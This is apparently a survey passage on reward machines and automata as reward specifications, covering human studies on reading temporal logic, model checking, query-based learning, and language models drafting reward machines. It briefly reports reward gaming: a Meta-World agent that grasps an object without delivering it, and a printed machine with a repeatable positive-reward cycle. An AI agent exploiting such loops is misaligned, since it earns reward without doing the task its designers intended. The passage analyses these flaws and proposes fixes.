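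To decide whether a policy's data can separate two automata, Murjani and Patel run the automata side by side and search the pairs of states the policy can reach. The data can separate them exactly when the search finds a pair in which the policy may take an action whose outcome the two automata predict differently. Their algorithm, PEC, then returns that pair and action as the missing experiment. PEC agreed with a brute-force check on all 3,700 pairs of models they tested, and it took 4.65 seconds to search about a million pairs of states. The fast version assumes that the set of actions the policy may take doesn't depend on the history.

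Similarly, "office" and "coffee, then office" predict different rewards only when the agent enters the office without coffee. If coffee lies on the only route, no policy can produce such a trace. On an open grid, some policies can, but an agent that always fetches coffee first never will. ISA's agent acts at random 10% of the time during training, so it can eventually produce one on an open grid, but such traces may be rare.

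PEC needs both candidate machines in advance, so somebody must already suspect that coffee matters before PEC can propose a trip to the office without coffee. How to decide the question for a whole class of possible machines is still open.

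## Reading, checking and writing automata as reward specifications

A designer who looks at the one-edge automaton "office" may notice that it leaves out the coffee, even if no trace from the grid could reveal the omission. People who call automata interpretable often mean that a reader can notice a wrong or missing rule in this way. The word can also mean that a reader can predict whether a given trace earns the reward, or correct the automaton so that it describes the intended task.

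Being able to read an automaton doesn't guarantee being able to spot its errors. A reader can correctly predict that the "office" automaton accepts ⟨{office}⟩ and still not notice that it should reject this trace.

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed four ways to measure whether a person understands a robot's reward function. The person can describe how the robot makes decisions, pick the relevant features from a list and weight them, choose the best of several behaviours, or demonstrate the best behaviour. They planned an experiment on rewards that are weighted sums of features, but the paper contains no results. For an automaton, the features would be observables and the demonstration would be a trace. All four measures compare the person's answers with the reward function itself, so a reader of the "office"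 automaton could get full marks on each without noticing the missing coffee, because finding it requires comparing the automaton with what the designer wanted.

### What helps a reader and what misleads

The Coffee automaton is small enough for a reader to follow any trace by hand, and the names of the observables connect each edge to something in the building. Automata over learned, unnamed symbols don't give the reader names to make that connection.

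The reader still has to know that the automaton stays in its current state when no formula is true, and that two of the negated literals are there only to keep it deterministic. A drawing program could hide those literals as long as they remain in the automaton.

A small automaton can also mislead readers. On the grid where coffee lies on the only route to the office, the overgeneral automaton is the smallest and therefore the easiest to read.

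Even a correct ISA automaton is limited as a specification, because it only restates, in terms of observables, a test for success that somebody has already programmed into the environment. If that test wrongly counts mail as coffee, ISA will learn an automaton that does the same. A designer may discover the bug by reading the automaton, but it contains no evidence of what the designer intended.

### Studies with human readers

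The studies below tested temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing sequences of events. Linear temporal logic (LTL) has operators for "always", "eventually", "in the next state" and "until". Signal temporal logic (STL) adds numerical values and time limits, so it can express "reach the flag within 20 steps".

Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) asked 62 people to check specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each person saw 30 pairs of a starting position and a specification. For each pair, they decided whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that satisfied it would win, whether no plan could satisfy it, or whether it allowed a losing plan.

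On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give about 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would give about 50%.

Participants tended to approve specifications, even invalid ones that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. The same shortcut would fail on the "office" automaton, because a reader who imagines the agent fetching coffee and delivering it would see that the automaton accepts this sequence and stop there.

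Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 participants who reported it were about equally confident when they were right and when they were wrong. The format of the specifications (formulas, indented English text or decision trees) made no significant difference to accuracy, although many participants preferred the English text.

Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable. None had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

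A follow-up experiment tried to make people search for counterexamples. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, gave 55 people ten specifications each for a similar game, with only two possible answers, valid and invalid. They divided the participants into three groups:

- The control group simply answered.
- A second group had to draw three winning routes before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid".
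- A third group did the same, and a program checked that each route satisfied the specification.

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the groups didn't differ significantly. The figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 45%, because guessing between two answers gives 50% on average. The exercise also had a gap, since three winning routes don't show that every permitted route wins.

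People do better when they only have to say what a formula means. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested two groups of students from a logic course and a group of researchers who had used LTL before.

| Group | Wrong when translating LTL into English | Wrong when translating English into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
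| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

People made about twice as many errors writing formulas as reading them. The most common writing mistake was leaving out "always", which turns a permanent rule into a rule about the first moment only. When reading, half of the students in the larger group and nine of the eleven in the smaller one forgot that "red until green" requires green to come on eventually.

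Some of these errors should be rarer with automata. The mistake about "until" has no close equivalent, because a reader can see from the diagram that a trace which never reaches uA doesn't count as a success. But Siu and colleagues asked whether everything the specification permits is acceptable, and that is just as hard to answer for an automaton, because a diagram with four states can accept infinitely many traces. Although the studies are only indirect evidence about automata, they give good reason to doubt that a designer will spot a missing requirement just by looking at the diagram.

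### Checking a stated rule

A program can search all of these traces if the designer states a rule for it to check. This is called model checking. Take the rule "no success without coffee":

1. Write the rule as a small automaton with two states, "no coffee yet" and "coffee seen".
2. Run it side by side with the Coffee automaton and record the pair of states they are in.
3. From every pair found so far, try every observation. The formulas mention only coffee, office and decoration, so there are eight cases to try.
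4. Report a violation if the search finds uA together with "no coffee yet".

| Current pair | Observation | Next pair |
|---|---|---|
| u0, no coffee yet | coffee without office | u1, coffee seen |
| u0, no coffee yet | coffee and office | uA, coffee seen |
| u0, no coffee yet | decoration without coffee | uR, no coffee yet |
| u1, coffee seen | office | uA, coffee seen |
| u1, coffee seen | decoration without office | uR, coffee seen |

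All other observations leave the pair unchanged. The search reaches five of the eight possible pairs, and the forbidden pair is not among them. The Coffee automaton therefore follows the rule on every trace, however long. For the "office" automaton, the same search finds a violation at the first step, with the trace ⟨{office}⟩.

For the rule "no success after breaking a decoration", the search reports the trace ⟨{coffee, office, decoration}⟩, which the Coffee automaton accepts because coffee ∧ office is true. That observation cannot occur on ISA's grids. If the designer adds this fact and the program skips impossible observations, the automaton passes the check. The designer then knows which assumption the automaton depends on and what to recheck before putting a decoration in the office.

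Model checking finds only violations of rules that somebody wrote down. A designer who overlooks the coffee when reading the diagram may also forget to write a rule about it. The rule can also be wrong, and the results of Greenman and colleagues suggest that people often make errors when translating requirements into logic.

### Asking about traces instead of formulas

The same kind of search can compare two automata, such as the two versions of the Coffee automaton from the hand-worked example, which label the edges at u1 differently. If a program runs both versions side by side and looks for a pair of states in which only one version has accepted, it finds the trace ⟨{coffee}, {office, decoration}⟩. Without reading any formulas, the designer can then decide whether the delivery counts when the agent reaches the office with coffee and breaks a decoration in the same step.

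Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, built a learner around such questions. It produces formulas in LTLf, a version of LTL for finite traces, and works as follows:

1. List all formulas up to a certain size that fit the traces labelled so far, and take a smallest one as the current hypothesis.
2. Choose a rival formula and look for a trace on which it disagrees with the hypothesis.
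3. If there is no such trace, the two are equivalent, so discard the rival.
4. Otherwise, ask the teacher whether the trace is acceptable, and discard every formula that gives the wrong answer.
5. Continue until no rivals remain.

In one example, a robot must follow every pickup with a delivery and may not pick up anything else in between. At one point, the learner's hypothesis requires only that a delivery come some time after each pickup. The learner asks the teacher about the trace ⟨{pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver}⟩, the teacher rejects it, and the correct formula becomes the new hypothesis.

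The teacher can also give hints in ordinary language, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup". With this hint, the learner found the formula after 16 labelled traces instead of 20.

Roy and Huang tested 36 target formulas. When the learner compared the hypothesis with all its rivals, it identified every target, among as many as 5.1 million candidates. After ten initial traces, it needed on average 6.2 more questions when traces could contain any sequence of events, and 2.5 when they had to be possible in a given environment. The teacher was a program that knew the target, so these figures don't account for the mistakes a person would make.

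Which traces the learner may query affects whether it can rule out overgeneral automata. On the grid where coffee lies on the only route to the office, a learner restricted to possible traces cannot distinguish "office" from "coffee, then office", but a learner that may query any sequence can query ⟨{office}⟩.

### Machines drafted by language models

A designer can also describe the task in words and let a language model write the machine. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a description and a picture of each environment. GPT-4o then wrote a reward machine, a short Python function to detect each event, and an English instruction for each state. The agent's policy receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction, which lets it reuse what it learned about "pick up the red key" for "pick up the blue key".

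A second model criticised each draft and the first one revised it, for several rounds. A person could take over the critic's role. In three of the seven groups of tasks, someone had to intervene:

- In UnlockPickup, the machine ignored the possibility that the agent drops the key. After a person pointed this out, the model added the transition.
- In KeyCorridor, the rewards were too rare. A person suggested rewarding progress such as entering a new room.
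- In Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, the agent learned to grasp the object without moving it to its destination. A person rescaled the rewards.

Agents with these machines came close to the maximum reward on three hard gridworld tasks where the other methods made no progress. In a Minecraft-like world, they learned to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond. These results are weak evidence that the machines are correct, because the agent received the environment's reward as well as the machine's. The machines printed in the paper contain several errors that a simple check would find.

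| Task | Problem in the printed version | A check that would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | Approaching, grasping and releasing the object earns 0.20 each time | Add up the rewards around every cycle |
| KeyCorridor | The machine finishes when the red door opens, before the agent reaches the goal | Compare the final state with the environment's success signal |
| Diamond | The rewards for stone, iron and diamond belong to transitions the machine doesn't have | Look up every rewarded transition |
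| UnlockToUnlock | "Entered goal room" is true anywhere in the five leftmost columns | Test the function on other layouts |

The first problem is the most serious. Creus Castanver and colleagues argue that their machines leave the optimal policy unchanged as long as no cycle has a positive total reward and the final reward is large enough, and they state that none of their machines has such a cycle. The Meta-World machine does have one. The agent earns 0.20 for approaching the object and 0.40 for grasping it. When it lets go, it loses 0.40 and returns to the initial state, so it gains 0.20 each time it repeats the cycle. A penalty of 0.60 would fix this. The error remained even though the machine has only five states and readable event names, and a person had already adjusted its rewards.

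The diamond error may exist only in the printed copy, since the agent did learn the whole sequence. The last error cannot be seen in the machine itself. The label "entered goal room" in the diagram sounds right, and a reader has to open the Python code to find the fixed coordinates.

In a larger test, several open models wrote machines for 1,000 small gridworld tasks without human corrections. Larger models produced correct machines and event detectors more often, but another language model judged whether they were correct.

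*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) used a stricter test, comparing drafts with machines written by experts. The drafts came from Gemma-4-31B, an open model that can also interpret images. For each environment, the model read all the task descriptions and chose a set of events, then wrote a machine for each task. It made ten attempts at each of 12 tasks, such as "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle", across three environments.

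| What the model received and wrote | Drafts equivalent to the expert's machine |
|---|---|
| Its own events; several small machines that a program combines | 114 of 120 |
| The expert's events; several small machines that a program combines | 120 of 120 |
| The expert's events; one machine for the whole task | 87 of 120 |

Parac and Ardon tested equivalence by comparing the shortest successful observation sequences, up to 15 observations long. The six failures in the first row were malformed machines (nondeterministic ones, for example), which a program can detect without knowing the task. On three robot tasks that allow events in several orders, all 30 attempts to write one large machine failed.

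These figures measure how well the model translates a clear description, but not what happens if the description leaves something out. They also don't explain the agents' success rates, because Parac and Ardon trained the agents with the experts' machines.

In that part of the experiment, the model only had to recognise events in images. On the gridworld it was right 99.6% of the time, and the agents succeeded in at least 95% of episodes. On the robot tasks it recognised an open window with 59% accuracy. The window was open in 36% of the images, so always answering "not open" would have been 64% accurate. On the task that required closing and locking both the drawer and the window, the agents succeeded in 53% of episodes, compared with 97% with correct labels. For these tasks, the model was better at writing the machine than at detecting its events.

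### Combining language models with traces and examples

In some methods, a language model helps a learning algorithm instead of writing the whole machine itself. Creus Castanver and colleagues describe two. LARL-RM (Alsadat et al., 2025) uses the model's text as feedback to an algorithm that learns reward machines with a SAT solver. In L\*LM (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2025), a language model answers the membership queries of L\*, and the method also uses expert demonstrations.

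L\*LM avoids one of the main difficulties of L\* in reinforcement learning, because a language model can answer a query about a sequence that the agent cannot reproduce. If the task description mentions coffee, the model can reject ⟨{office}⟩ without the agent having to visit the office. But the answer depends on the description and the model's general knowledge, and a wrong answer can distort the automaton just as a failed attempt by the agent can.

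### How written and learned automata go wrong

A learned automaton fits the recorded traces, so its errors concern sequences the agent has not produced. A written automaton reflects its writer's idea of the task, so it can be wrong even about common sequences, and about events the writer didn't think of, such as the dropped key in UnlockPickup. An agent that explores at random will probably drop a key eventually, so a learner would have a good chance of seeing what follows.

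Written machines can be better than learned ones at including requirements that the environment enforces. Parac and Ardon's prompts included the physical constraints of each environment, and the resulting machines required the agent to unlock a drawer before opening it, even when the task description didn't mention the lock. ISA could leave out the unlocking step, just as it can leave out the coffee.

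Because the errors differ, comparing a written automaton with a learned one can expose mistakes in both. Suppose a designer writes "coffee, then office" for the Coffee task, with one edge labelled "coffee" and another labelled "office":

- If ISA learned the "office" automaton on the grid with a single route, the two disagree on ⟨{office}⟩. The designer rejects this trace, so the learned automaton is wrong.
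- If ISA learned the full Coffee automaton on many grids, the two disagree on ⟨{coffee, office}⟩, where a coffee machine stands in the office. The designer accepts this trace, so the written automaton is wrong.

The comparison can't find an error that both automata share. If the designer forgets to mention the coffee, and the coffee is on the only route to the office in every training grid, both automata will consist of a single edge labelled "office", and the search will find no difference.
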